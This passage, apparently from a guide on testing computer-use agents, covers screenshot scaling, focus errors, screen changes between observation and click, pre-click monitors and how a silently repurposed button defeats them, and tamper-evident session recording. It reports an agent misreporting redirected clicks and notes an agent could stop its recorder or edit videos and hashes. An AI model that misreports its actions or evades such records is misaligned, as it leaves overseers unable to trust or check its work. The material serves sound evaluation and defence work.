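A harness may also shrink screenshots because models accept images only up to a certain size. With Anthropic's previous tool, the developer declared the display size, and the API shrank any larger image without reporting it. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) identifies this downscaling as the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions.

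For the Claude 4.6 family, the limits were 1568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. A 2560×1440 screenshot has about 3.69 million pixels, so the API had to multiply both dimensions by

min(1, 1568/2560, √(1.15/3.69)) ≈ 0.56

The model therefore received an image about 1430 pixels wide, while the harness used coordinates on a scale of 2560. The fix is to shrink the screenshot before sending it, declare the reduced size, and convert the model's coordinates back to the original scale. Anthropic found this more valuable than almost any other change, but published no figures for the improvement.

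Claude Opus 4.7 and later models accept images of up to 2576 pixels on the longer side and up to 4,784 visual tokens, the units in which the model processes an image. Anthropic calculates the token count by dividing the width and height by 28, rounding each result up and multiplying the two. A 2560×1440 screenshot just fits, at 92 × 52 = 4,784 tokens. A stricter limit applies to requests with more than 20 images, for which Anthropic advises keeping both sides to 2000 pixels or less. A harness that sends all its earlier screenshots with each request could therefore work at first and fail later in the run.

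The August 2026 toolset rejects an oversized screenshot instead of shrinking it. This helps testers, because an error message is much easier to notice than a series of slightly misplaced clicks.

OpenAI recommends the "original" setting for screenshots, but this setting can still shrink images that exceed a model's limits. When OpenAI's guide covered GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, it gave a maximum of 10.24 million pixels, enough for a 3840×2160 display at full size.

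Even with correct conversion, shrinking an image makes small controls harder to hit. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a display 3840 pixels wide has this width in an image of 1280:

16 × 1280/3840 ≈ 5.3 pixels

If the model's estimate of the checkbox's centre is off by three image pixels, the click lands nine display pixels from the centre. The checkbox's edge is eight display pixels from its centre, so the click misses. In an image 2560 pixels wide, the checkbox would be almost 11 pixels wide, and the same error would move the click by 4.5 display pixels, so the click would still hit the checkbox.

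Anthropic reports that ordinary buttons, menu items and input fields are reliable targets at all the resolutions it recommends. Checkboxes, small arrows and icons are harder to hit. Increasing the display scaling or browser zoom makes them easier to click, and keyboard shortcuts avoid the click altogether. Testers comparing several agents should apply any such change to all of them, because it makes the task easier.

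Anthropic's zoom primitive lets the model inspect part of the screen in more detail. Suppose the model zooms in on the rectangle from (100, 200) to (400, 350) in the 1280×720 screenshot. The harness captures the corresponding 600×300 pixels of the real display and enlarges them to 1280×640. If a button appears at (640, 320), the centre of the enlarged image, the model must still give its position in the full screenshot, (250, 275). The harness then clicks at (500, 550) on the display.

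Zoom therefore helps the model read small text and recognise small controls, but it adds a conversion that the model has to do itself. Zoom's effect on accuracy is hard to judge from published scores. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives a score of 81.5% with zoom on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating controls in screenshots of professional software. That score measures the model and the zooming together.

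### Text that goes to the wrong field

Typed text can go to the wrong place even when every click lands correctly. Suppose the agent in the spreadsheet task presses Ctrl+F to find the old figure. Calc opens a search box at the bottom of the window and moves the keyboard focus there. The agent types 1200 and presses Enter. Calc selects cell B7, but the focus stays in the search box. The next screenshot shows an outline around B7, much as it would if the agent had clicked the cell.

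The model now requests the text 1450, then Enter, then Ctrl+S. The digits go into the search box, Enter starts another search, and B7 still contains 1,200. The last three entries in the action log match those of a successful run, and the harness reports no error. A screenshot taken after the typing would show the digits in the search box.

Clicking B7 immediately before typing would have prevented this. But if the click lands one row too low, the agent overwrites the figure in B8, which is worse than leaving B7 unchanged because the user never mentioned B8. Anthropic lists spreadsheets among the current limitations of its tool. It recommends selecting cells with the separate press and release requests and modifier keys, and warns that complex operations may take several attempts.

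Toolsets can make focus errors less likely by combining the click with the typing. Google's typing command for Gemini 2.5 took a point and the text. By default, it clicked the point, cleared the field, typed the text and pressed Enter, which could submit an unfinished form if the model didn't turn off the final Enter. The current command takes only the text and an optional Enter, which is off by default, so the model has to set the focus first.

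Google's sample code for the current command still clears the field before typing, by pressing Command+A, then Backspace. Command+A selects all the text on a Mac, but Windows and Linux use Ctrl+A. If a developer ran this code unchanged on Linux, with the text cursor at the end of a web form field containing 1200, Backspace would delete only the last digit, and typing 1450 would produce 1201450. In a spreadsheet, the correct shortcut is also dangerous, because it may select every cell on the sheet.

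The harness can also set the focus itself. OpenAI's desktop example brings a text editor into focus before every action, which works because only one window matters in that example. In a larger task, the harness would have to know which field the model intended, and a request to type does not specify the field.

A harness for a browser can sometimes check where a click will land. In one of OpenAI's examples, the harness gets the position of the only control that the agent may use from the browser. It blocks any click outside that control, and it repeats the check just before clicking in case the page has changed. This protects against conversion errors and poor aim. But someone has to identify the permitted control in advance, so the method suits a fixed procedure better than a test of whether the agent can work out what to do on its own.

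### Finding out why a click missed

The direction and size of a miss usually suggest its cause. The first four rows of this table largely follow Anthropic's guidance, and the last row covers the focus errors described above.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks are always off in the same direction | The harness doesn't convert coordinates or uses the wrong image size, or the API shrinks the screenshot | Shrink the screenshot before sending it and calculate the ratio from that size; on a Mac, allow for the doubled pixels |
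| Clicks land near a small target but miss it | The target covers too few pixels, or resizing changed the image's proportions | Use zoom, enlarge the controls, keep the proportions or use the keyboard |
| The model clicks the wrong element | The instruction fits several elements, or similar ones are close together | Describe the element's appearance and position, or divide the task into smaller steps |
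| A menu is missing from the screenshot | The operating system draws the menu outside the area that the harness captures | Use the keyboard or a script, or capture the whole desktop |
| Text appears in the wrong field | The focus moved, or an earlier click missed | Click the field just before typing, then check the next screenshot |

Some harnesses capture only the web page, so their screenshots omit drop-down menus that the operating system draws separately. After opening such a menu, the model receives a screenshot without it and may click the same place again. A tester watching the full desktop would see the menu open each time and might wrongly conclude that the model was ignoring it.

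For other misses, Anthropic suggests marking the model's chosen points on the screenshots. This helps separate the model's errors from the harness's. If the mark is on the correct button but the click landed elsewhere, the harness converted the point wrongly. If the mark is beside the button, the model misjudged the position. The marks should go on the image the model received, because a larger original may show details that were missing from it.

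Querying the harness for the pointer's position is a less reliable check, because the harness converts the position back to the screenshot's scale before reporting it. If it uses the same wrong ratio in both directions, the errors cancel and the reported position matches the requested one.

Anthropic also tested three popular remedies. Splitting the screenshot into tiles sent separately and drawing a coordinate grid over the image brought no consistent improvement, and changing the resizing algorithm made no difference. Anthropic ran these tests internally and published no scores, so the remedies might help slightly in particular applications. Still, a developer with misplaced clicks should check the image size and the conversion first.

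Most of the available advice comes from models that are no longer the latest:

| Advice | Source | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Start with 1280×720 | Anthropic | Claude 4.6 family |
| Start with 1920×1080 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Put the written instruction before the screenshot | Anthropic | Claude 4.6 family and Opus 4.7 |
| Use zoom for crowded screens | Anthropic | Claude 4.6 family and Opus 4.7 |
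| Don't expect gains from tiles, grids or other resizing algorithms | Anthropic | Claude 4.6 family and Opus 4.7 |
| When shrinking screenshots, use 1440×900 or 1600×900 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5; OpenAI repeats it in its current guide |
| Use a 1440×900 screen | Google | Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview |

Click accuracy can differ even between models of the same generation. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than Claude Opus 4.6, which was stronger at reasoning. Opus 4.7 was about as precise as Sonnet 4.6.

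Anthropic's current documentation, which covers the Claude 5 models, still suggests a resolution of 1024×768 or 1280×720 for general desktop work and advises against going above 1920×1080, although these models accept images with about three times as many pixels as the Claude 4.6 family. A developer using one of them could compare click accuracy at 1280×720 and 1920×1080 by putting targets of known size in different parts of the screen and counting the hits.

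## The delay between seeing and acting

A click can go wrong even when the model aims well and the harness converts the coordinates correctly, because the model chose the point from an old picture. The application keeps running while the model reasons about the latest screenshot. The observation-to-action gap is the time from the capture of the screenshot, T_obs, to the sending of the input, T_act:

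Δ = T_act − T_obs

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured this delay on ten OSWorld tasks that involved files, a terminal and a browser. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The sample is small, and every run used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. Given the standard deviation of 3.59 seconds, the true mean for such tasks could plausibly be from about 4 to 9 seconds. When Xu ran the model repeatedly on one simple checkout page, the delay averaged only 4.06 seconds.

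### Where the time goes

Computer-use agents spend most of their time on the model's reasoning. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed an open-source agent, Agent S2, on 37 OSWorld tasks with GPT-4.1 as its main model. Planning the next action and reflecting on the last one took 75% to 94% of the time, depending on the application. Taking screenshots and sending inputs each took less than 4%. Late steps could last three times as long as early ones, because the agent sent the run's whole history with every request. The leading agents at the time also used 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as the tasks needed.

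Agents have become much faster since then, but the model still accounts for most of the time. In *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged 89.5 seconds per OSWorld task on its low reasoning setting. Carrying out inputs and returning screenshots took 12.7 seconds of this, or about 14%.

Part of that 14% is deliberate, because harnesses usually pause after each input, often for two seconds, so that the application can respond before the next screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster version that returned a screenshot within milliseconds, but the average task then took longer, at 99.0 seconds. Some screenshots showed the application before it had reacted. In one run, the agent opened a Save As dialog, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and requested another 5.8 seconds later.

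No fixed pause after an input suits every step, because the time the screen takes to settle varies widely. On 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found that the screen took a median of 1.22 seconds to settle, but more than 15 seconds in the slowest 1% of cases.

### A dialog that opens in the gap

Suppose the agent in the spreadsheet task has clicked B7, and the latest screenshot shows the cell selected. While the model is deciding to type 1450 and press Enter, the operating system opens a dialog offering to install an update, and the dialog takes the keyboard focus. When the agent sends the keystrokes, the digits have no effect, and Enter presses the dialog's default button, which closes the dialog and starts the installation. In the next screenshot B7 still contains 1,200, and the reason is not visible on the screen or in the action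 log.

For a click at a point c, Xu's definition of this kind of error has two conditions:

- at T_obs, the element that the agent intends to click is at c;
- at T_act, a different element is at c and receives the click.

Xu also requires an attacker to control the second element, but the other conditions can arise by accident. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a news site where a late-loading advertisement covers the link the agent was about to click.

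Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The classic case involves files: a program checks that it may open a file, and someone substitutes another file before the program opens it. For a computer-use agent, the screenshot is the check and the input is the use. Jiang and colleagues write the condition more generally:

Bind(a, s_check) ≠ Bind(a, s_use)

Here Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. This version also covers keystrokes that go to a new dialog, and cases where nothing on the page moves. For example, if a user wants a ticket for at most $600 and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the model is reasoning, the click lands on the right button but buys a ticket over the user's limit.

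On ordinary office tasks, most screen changes between the screenshot and the input are harmless. Su and colleagues found such changes in 17.4% of steps, but the area around the target changed in only 1.2% of the actions aimed at a particular point. If changes near the target occur independently, a run with 50 of these actions still has about a 45% chance of at least one. The rate may well be higher on a computer in daily use, which receives messages and reminders that a test machine does not.

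Both Xu and Jiang's team also caused such errors on purpose by changing the screen during the gap. In one of Xu's tests, all 45 of Claude Opus 4.6's clicks went to a control the model had not chosen. The model consistently reported clicking the intended button, so its own account of a run is poor evidence of where a click went.

### Checking again just before the click

Xu's proposed defence takes a fresh screenshot immediately before each click and compares it with the one the model used. It also compares the lists of open windows. Any one of three differences cancels the click:

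| What the harness compares | When it cancels the click |
|---|---|
| A patch of 160×160 pixels around the target point | A similarity score, which is 1 for identical patches, falls below 0.92 |
| The rest of the screen | More than 0.2% of the pixels change noticeably |
| The list of open windows | A new window has a word such as "alert" or "security" in its title |

In Xu's tests with Claude Opus 4.6, this defence added less than 0.1 seconds per click and stopped all 180 attempts to interfere by covering the screen or swapping windows. It stopped none of 30 harmless actions, but with so small a sample, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%.

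The defence almost completely failed when a web page changed what a button did without changing how it looked. The two screenshots were identical and no new window appeared, so the harness had nothing to detect. It cancelled one of 45 such clicks, and Xu attributes that cancellation to an unrelated animation.

Su and colleagues later tested the same defence in their own harness, against a method they had developed. Each check took 1.4 seconds, much longer than Xu had reported, because the harness had to fetch a new screenshot and the window list. On OSWorld-Verified, the defence cancelled 3.5 clicks per 100 steps and made little difference to success. On 49 web tasks with constantly changing pages, where the window check did not apply, success fell from 39.5% to 33.3%. Results varied by about four points between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The likely cause is that the pixel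 comparison cannot distinguish a routine refresh from a change that matters. On a 1920×1080 screen, 0.2% of the pixels is an area of about 64×64, and a live dashboard can easily change that much every second.

### Why the check and the click stay separate

Jiang and colleagues attribute the problem to browsers having no command that checks the page and clicks in a single step, so the page can always change between the check and the click. They tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases, five of them on real websites. Seven agents failed every case. The other three, which select page elements by identity instead of by coordinates, handled all the layout changes but still failed when a price changed or a login code expired.

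The team's remedy is a monitor that uses the browser's change notifications to record changes to the page's structure, text and element sizes while the model reasons. If it has recorded any changes by the time the agent is ready to act, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user. Because the monitor reads the page itself, it can detect changes that alter no pixels, but it cannot detect a desktop dialog outside the browser.

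The researchers added the monitor to an OpenAI sample agent and ran each case ten times. The agent never made the error with the monitor, but made it in every case without it, even when the prompt warned it to watch for page updates. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the final check and the click. The tests measured whether the agent avoided the error, not whether it completed the task. An agent that needs ten seconds to enter a code valid for five will not finish the task, even if the harness reliably cancels the late attempt. The researchers also acknowledge that harmless refreshes can set off the monitor.

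To close the remaining gap, they suggest two possible additions to browsers. One would briefly freeze part of a page while the agent acts. The other would let the agent attach a condition to a click, such as that the same button is still in the same place, and the browser would click only if the condition held.

### After a cancelled click

Once the harness cancels a click, the agent usually has to look again and choose a new action, which adds another delay. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested when looking again helps. In one of their tasks, an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B had to click a moving balloon. At 8 pixels per second, the agent always succeeded if the interface paused while it reasoned and always failed if the balloon kept moving, even though its clicks arrived before the deadline.

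They then compared three responses to the movement, with 100 trials of each:

| Balloon's movement | Keep the original click | Run the model again | Update only the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One jump of 96 pixels | 0 | 99 | 100 |

Running the model again turned success into failure at the slowest of these speeds, because the extra call gave the balloon time to move out of reach. It worked well only when the balloon jumped once and then stayed still. A dialog that opens and waits for an answer is similar, so running the model again is reasonable there. Updating the position worked every time and took about a millisecond, but it relied on code written for that task, and it can't help when the right action itself has changed.

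Chen and Wang argue that the length of the delay alone does not explain a failure. The relevant change may disappear before any screenshot captures it, or the agent may ignore a newer screenshot. The screen may also change after the agent has committed to an action, or the action may arrive too late. Checking the screen before clicking helps only if the change is visible by then.

Su and colleagues' own method uses a small model to examine frames throughout the task as the screen changes. This model can interrupt the main model's reasoning, cancel an outdated input, or end the pause after an input once the screen has settled. On the 49 changing web tasks, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, a gain not much larger than the variation between runs. On OSWorld-Verified, success was about the same with and without the method, which cancelled only 0.03 actions per task. The method still cut the time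 spent outside the main model's reasoning by a third, mostly by shortening pauses. It does not help when the screen changes faster than the agent can reason.

A test can hide all of these problems if it pauses the application while the model reasons. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) offers three clocks, which advance the environment by the model's actual response time, by a time calculated from the number of tokens it generates, or not at all. A score from the paused clock measures whether the agent chooses well, but not whether its choice would still be right when the input arrived.

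### Several inputs from one picture

An agent can save time by choosing several inputs from the same screenshot, as Anthropic's current tool allows. Anthropic calls such a sequence a batch action, and it usually ends with a single screenshot.

Aggarwal and colleagues measured the gain by running GPT-6 Astra, on its highest tested reasoning setting, with and without batches on 50 OSWorld tasks. It scored 91.6% both ways, but its average time fell from 183 seconds with one action per screenshot to 127 seconds with batches. The results for Kimi K3, an open model, were mixed. On its maximum reasoning setting, batches cut the time from 606 to 444 seconds and raised the score by four points. On its high setting, they increased the time from 305 to 358 seconds and lowered the score by two points, or one task.

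Later inputs in a batch often depend on earlier ones, so Anthropic tells developers to stop the batch at the first failure. The harness reports which input failed and marks the rest as not executed, and the model then plans again. The harness can only stop for failures it detects, so a batch continues after a click on the wrong cell.

Batches can also cause focus errors without any outside event. Suppose the user wants 1,450 in B7 and 900 in B8, and the model requests 1450, Enter, Ctrl+S, 900 and Enter in one batch. Ctrl+S opens Calc's file format dialog, so the 900 goes to the dialog and the final Enter presses its default button. The closing screenshot shows B8 unchanged and no dialog. Comparing the screen with the model's last screenshot would not be a good safeguard here, because the agent's first input has already changed the screen.

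When developers ask a person to confirm important actions, Anthropic advises asking before each input, because a single batch of inputs can complete a multistep action. A person who approves a whole batch at the start might approve a payment before the page showing the final amount has appeared.

Batching saves time but leaves a less complete visual record. In the batched runs, GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.9 actions in 7.1 batches. With one screenshot per batch, nearly two thirds of the actions would have no screenshot of their own. The format question in the example would not appear in any frame unless the harness recorded the screen independently of the model's requests.

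## Recording a session so that it can serve as evidence

A recording that doesn't depend on the model's requests can fill the gaps that batches leave. How detailed it should be depends on what the reviewer will want to find out.

### Separate frames or continuous video

The simplest record has one frame per step, usually the screenshot the harness sent to the model. It shows the visual information available to the model when it chose each action, but not what happened on the screen while the model was reasoning.

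Continuous video covers those periods too. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides recordings of people, not agents, doing about 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop applications. The videos have 30 frames a second and no cuts, and total about 55 hours, or 6 million frames. The recorder also logged every click, drag, scroll and keystroke to the millisecond. Screenshots with click positions would have lost the pointer's path and the application's visual feedback between actions. An agent's pointer often jumps straight to its target, so for agents the feedback is probably more useful than the path.

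Testers should record video rather than single frames, because they can extract frames from a video later but can't do the reverse. The harness should still keep the exact images it sent to the model, because they may be less legible than the video.

*How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used video to study the route an agent takes as well as its result. The study ran 11 models on 169 tasks in ten Android apps. Each recording started before the agent's first decision and stopped after the run ended, and the harness logged the time of each action. Software cut the video into one clip per step, and AI evaluators labelled each step as progress, a detour, a return from a detour or no change. Of the 1,294 successful runs, 51% contained a detour or a loop, which a final screenshot would not have shown. Human experts checked only a 10% sample of the labels, so the 51% figure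 depends on the AI evaluators' accuracy.

### How many frames a second

Suppose a message stays on the screen for d seconds and the recorder takes a frame every t seconds. If the message appears at a random moment, the chance that at least one frame shows it is

P = min(1, d/t)

At 30 frames a second, a message that lasts half a second appears in about 15 frames, so the recorder will capture it unless it drops frames. With five seconds between frames, the chance of capturing it is 0.5/5, or 10%.

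| Frame rate | Frames in a ten-minute run | Chance of catching a 0.5-second message | Chance of catching a 3-second message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 a second | 18,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 a second | 1,800 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 a second | 600 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 every 5 seconds | 120 | 10% | 60% |

Two frames a second would be enough to capture the half-second message. Higher rates help when the reviewer needs to know the order of events that happen close together.

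The five-second interval comes from *StreamEmbed* (2026), which used it to build a searchable screen history of an agent doing 184 tasks on a simulated user's computer, partly so that people could later verify what the agent did. Such a history is good for finding out which document was open at a certain time, but it can miss a brief error message, so a reviewer shouldn't treat the absence of one as evidence that none appeared.

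The formula overestimates how often screenshots taken once per step will catch a brief event, because their timing isn't random. If the harness waits two seconds after each input before taking a screenshot, it will miss a message that appears immediately after a click and lasts half a second, however many times the agent repeats the click.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, tried to make such messages available to the agent itself. The usual loop gave it a screenshot every three to five seconds, and they added samples of the screen about three times a second in between. Their full system also transcribed speech and had the model describe new images in writing. On 100 tasks with changing or spoken content, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 38% to 82%. The extra images contributed only about one point until the model also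 described them. Without these additions, an agent may miss events that a reviewer can see in the video. Images don't capture speech, so a run that involves a phone call or a meeting also needs a sound recording.

To save space, Li and Shi's sampler skipped a frame if fewer than 1% of the pixels had changed since the last one it kept. In a 1280×720 image, 1% is 9,216 pixels, or a 96×96 square. Changing 1,200 to 1,450 in cell B7 alters far fewer pixels, so a recorder with this rule could miss the edit the user requested.

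### Before the action or after it

A frame captured before an action shows the state of the screen when the agent acted, and often what it was trying to click, while a frame captured afterward may show the effect. If the record doesn't specify which kind of frame it contains, a reviewer can conclude the opposite of what happened.

Suppose the user asks the agent to turn on a setting that makes backup copies of the spreadsheet. The record contains one click on the checkbox and one frame, in which the box is ticked. If the harness took the frame after the click, the agent turned the setting on and the task succeeded. If it took the frame before the click, the setting was already on and the agent turned it off.

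Collections of recorded runs differ in whether frame i comes before or after action i. *VeriCUA* (2026), which describes a verifier for several collections, therefore requires this to be stated for each one. One of its collections, OSReward, has only frames from before the actions. A recording like this has no frame showing the result of the last action. That doesn't matter if the agent's last action only announces that it has finished, but it matters a great deal if the last action is the click that saves the file.

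A frame captured at the instant of the click is often a poor "before" picture. *T2T Technical Report* (2026), which describes a way to turn video tutorials into training data, notes that a menu item may disappear as soon as someone clicks it, so its software searches backwards through the video for the latest frame in which the target is fully visible. To judge what an agent intended, however, a reviewer needs the screenshot the model used, which may be several seconds older. The video frame from just before the click shows what was under the pointer when the input arrived. If a dialog opened between the two, the reviewer needs both pictures to detect it.

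It is also hard to choose when to take the "after" picture, because an early frame may show the application before it has responded and a late one may include unrelated changes. For *Desktop-Delta Bench*, Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) recorded people using Linux applications at ten frames a second. For each action, they took the last frame before a one-second window and the first frame after it. Human reviewers then excluded 43% of the 2,732 pairs as ambiguous, for instance because more than one action could have produced the same change.

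*Work2Skill* (2026) describes a recorder for human demonstrations that can wait to save a frame until the screen has changed and then stayed the same for two checks in a row. If the screen doesn't settle in time, the recorder may save the frame anyway and flag it for review. The screen can also settle before an action has finished, since a page that says "Saving…" may look the same for several seconds.

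### What to keep beside the pictures

A reviewer can't reliably reconstruct the inputs from before and after frames, even good ones. Pillai and colleagues tested eight models on their before-and-after pairs, and the best model identified the exact key combination in only 46.4% of the cases where someone had pressed one. The harness already has the inputs and only needs to save them.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
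|---|---|
| Exact images sent to the model | What could the model see when it chose the action? |
| Video of the whole desktop | What appeared between steps, and what was under the pointer when the input arrived? |
| Action log | Which inputs did the harness send? |
| Accessibility tree | What was the control called, and was it ticked or disabled? |
| Times from a common clock | Did the change on the screen come before or after the input? |
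| Snapshot of the machine at the end | What did the files and settings contain? |

The times are useful even if the frames are numbered, because files lose their order when someone copies or renames them. The best model that Pillai and colleagues tested put three frames from one recording in the right order only 65% of the time.

Times from different machines may also differ. The recorder in *Work2Skill* measures input times from the first captured frame, not from the request to start recording, because a slow start would otherwise shift every action relative to the video. When it records a remote computer, it won't start if the two clocks differ by more than two seconds. A smaller error is still enough to mix up the order of events in the checkbox example. A tester can measure the error by having the harness make a visible change at the start and end of the run and log the time of each.

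An accessibility tree may also be out of date or incomplete. By default, the same recorder collects one every two seconds on Linux and stops at six levels of nesting or 400 elements. The tree recorded closest in time to a click may therefore describe the window before a dialog opened, or omit a deeply nested button.

The snapshot lets a reviewer run a new state check months later, when someone thinks of a question that nobody asked at the time.

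Shrinking the frames or compressing the video heavily can erase small details, such as the icon that distinguishes a saved file from an unsaved one in Calc, so it makes sense to store the frames at full size and shrink copies when necessary. *EVIDENT* (2026) explains that an AI judge needs smaller images if it is given all the screenshots of a long run at once. Its own system avoids this by extracting written evidence from each screenshot separately.

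The recording should cover every display the agent can use. If it covers only the browser window, the reviewer won't see a system dialog that took the keyboard focus.

### What recording products leave out

Several products now record agents automatically. Their makers mostly intend the videos for developers who want to see quickly whether a feature works, and edit them accordingly.

Warp's *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings* describes a tool for software developers in which the agent starts and stops the recording. Warp then cuts the periods when the agent is planning or waiting, adds labels and click marks, and uploads the result. Warp calls the video "concrete proof". The page is good evidence of how the tool edits a video, but it reports no test of whether people draw correct conclusions from watching one.

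If an update dialog appears and disappears while the model is reasoning, the edited video could go straight from the selected cell to the next keystroke, and a reviewer would not know the dialog had appeared.

Argent's *Screen recording* describes a similar tool for phone apps. It removes only passages in which the screen doesn't change, and in local recordings it keeps the first second of each. This should preserve the dialog but not how long it stayed open, so a reviewer couldn't tell whether an agent waited one second or one minute at a payment page before approving it. Argent can also keep the full recording in real time.

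Both tools draw marks where the agent clicked or tapped. These help a viewer follow the action, but they can cover a small icon. They may also make the viewer too sure that a click worked, since a mark at the right point doesn't show that the application received the click or that the intended button was still there. Argent can leave the marks out.

Size and time limits can remove whole parts of a run:

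| Limit or rule | What the reviewer loses |
|---|---|
| Warp stops recording after ten minutes or at 1 GiB | The end of a long run |
| Argent keeps at most 2 GB from a remote phone simulator | The beginning, without a warning |
| Warp discards the recording if someone cancels the conversation | The whole recording |

Ten minutes is not especially long for a session, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 took slightly longer on average to do an OpenComputer task through the screen. Losing the beginning of a recording may be worse than losing the end, because the remaining video can show a correct final spreadsheet but omit the agent opening the user's email. Discarding recordings of cancelled runs also biases any collection of recordings, since people are especially likely to cancel a run when they notice something wrong.

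These edits do little harm if the tester keeps the original. *Best Practices for Maintaining the Integrity of Imagery* (2024), a draft (version 1.1) from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), recommends storing images unaltered and working only on copies. It classifies the processed versions as derivative evidence, which needs its own protection against later changes. A tester could use the short, annotated video to find the relevant moment and then examine that moment in the original.

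### Custody, hashes and signatures

A recording is stronger evidence if the agent could not have altered it. With Warp and Argent, the agent decides when to start and stop recording, so it might act before the recording begins, perhaps without meaning to hide anything. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by having the harness start the video. Recording from outside the virtual machine also helps, because an agent that can run commands inside it might stop the recorder or delete the file.

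*Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022) is official guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on what to do with the file after recording. It is mainly for people who look after police evidence, but most of it applies equally well to recordings of agents. It recommends documenting where a file came from, how it was created and who has handled it. For an agent run, that would include the harness version, the capture settings and any interruption in the recording.

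They also recommend calculating a hash, a short value computed from the file's contents. With a secure method, changing even one bit of the file gives a different hash. If a video's hash still matches the one from the day of the run, the file has not changed. A mismatch may result from accidental damage, so it does not prove tampering. A backup copy can replace a damaged file, and separate hashes for parts of the file show which parts are still intact.

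Guttman and colleagues list several ways this protection can fail. Someone may change the file before it is first hashed, or change it later and replace the old hash with a new one. They therefore advise hashing the file as soon as possible after collection and storing the hash where nobody with access to the evidence can alter it. An agent that can edit both the video and the list of hashes could defeat the check.

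A digital signature adds information about the source. The recorder encrypts the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. This links the file to the private key, though not necessarily to a particular person, since someone else may have obtained the key.

Bernstein's *Browser / computer-use adapter (computer_use)*, the documentation for a system that runs AI agents, applies these methods to each action separately. In simplified notation, with H for the hash function, it calculates

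oᵢ = H(screenshot before action i, summary of the page's structure)

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, oᵢ, action i)

Each value c depends on the one before it, so the values form a chain, and the system signs each entry. If someone changes one byte of the screenshot before action 3, the screenshot no longer matches o₃, and a check of the chain identifies action 3 as the first problem. Removing action 3 from the middle also breaks the chain. Removing the last few actions leaves a shorter chain that is still consistent, so the tester needs to keep the final value separately.

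Even an intact chain doesn't show that the capture was complete or accurate. If the harness captured the wrong window, or received a false image from a compromised virtual machine, it would still hash and sign that image. Bernstein's chain also includes only the screenshot taken before each action, so the signed record has no image of the last action's result.

SWGDE distinguishes integrity from authentication. Integrity means that the images have remained "complete and unaltered" since they were acquired or created. Authentication means establishing that they accurately represent what they are supposed to show, or establishing where they came from. A matching hash supports integrity. To authenticate a video, a tester could compare it with the action log and the final files, preferably using records from parts of the system the agent doesn't control.

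### Passwords and other people's data

A full recording of someone's computer may contain passwords, private messages and the names of people who never agreed to take part. The harness can hide some of this, but the reviewer may need the hidden material.

By default, the recorder in *Work2Skill* saves only the fact that typing took place, not the individual keystrokes. Warp labels typed text as "typing…" in its video. With either record, a reviewer can tell whether the agent typed 1450 or 14500 only if the figure is visible in the recorded image. Warp's label also gives limited protection, because ordinary text still appears in the field where the agent typed it.

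On Android, Argent records secure screens, such as password fields, as black. This protects the password, but the reviewer can't see which message the application displayed there or whether the agent entered anything.

Bernstein saves a hash of the typed text instead of the text itself. A reviewer who expects 1450 can hash that value and check whether it matches. If the hash doesn't use a secret key, anyone else can do the same, so short entries are easy to guess. A computer can try all 10,000 four-digit PINs in well under a second.

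Removing private data after the run is much harder than keeping it out. Guttman and colleagues note that a file usually exists in several copies and that selective deletion is generally infeasible. They also advise scepticism about anonymisation, because other details may still identify the person.

In a test, the simplest way to keep private information out of the recording is to use invented people and test accounts. When an agent works on a user's real email, the operator could instead encrypt the original recording, limit who can open it, and give most reviewers a masked copy. The copy should visibly mark anything the operator has hidden, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake a covered message for an empty screen.

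## Judging from the recording whether the task was done

A model judge receives the user's instruction and part of the record of a run, and returns a verdict, usually with a short explanation. Its developer chooses which frames to include and whether to add the action log and the agent's written reasoning. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 27 models the same material, which was much more than some judges receive: the last five frames, with each click circled in red, and the full text of the agent's actions and reasoning.

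### The last frame alone

The judge that uses the least compute receives only the instruction and the final screenshot. In the spreadsheet task, that screenshot is almost no help in deciding whether the agent saved the file.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2025), in *Are We Done Yet?*, tested five models as judges on macOS. Three agents attempted 1,260 tasks across 42 built-in applications, and people labelled the results. The best pairing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judging the agent UI-TARS, matched the human labels 73% of the time, and the worst pairing 52%. Even so, giving the agent the judge's explanation after a rejection and letting it try again from where it had stopped raised success rates by a relative 27% on average. Wrongly passing a run leaves the task unfinished, while wrongly rejecting one only leads to another attempt, unless the agent undoes finished work.

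Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *CUAAudit*, ran the same five models on three benchmarks and compared their verdicts with the benchmarks' own scripts. The two commercial models did best:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, accuracy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accuracy | Kappa between the two | GPT-4o, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
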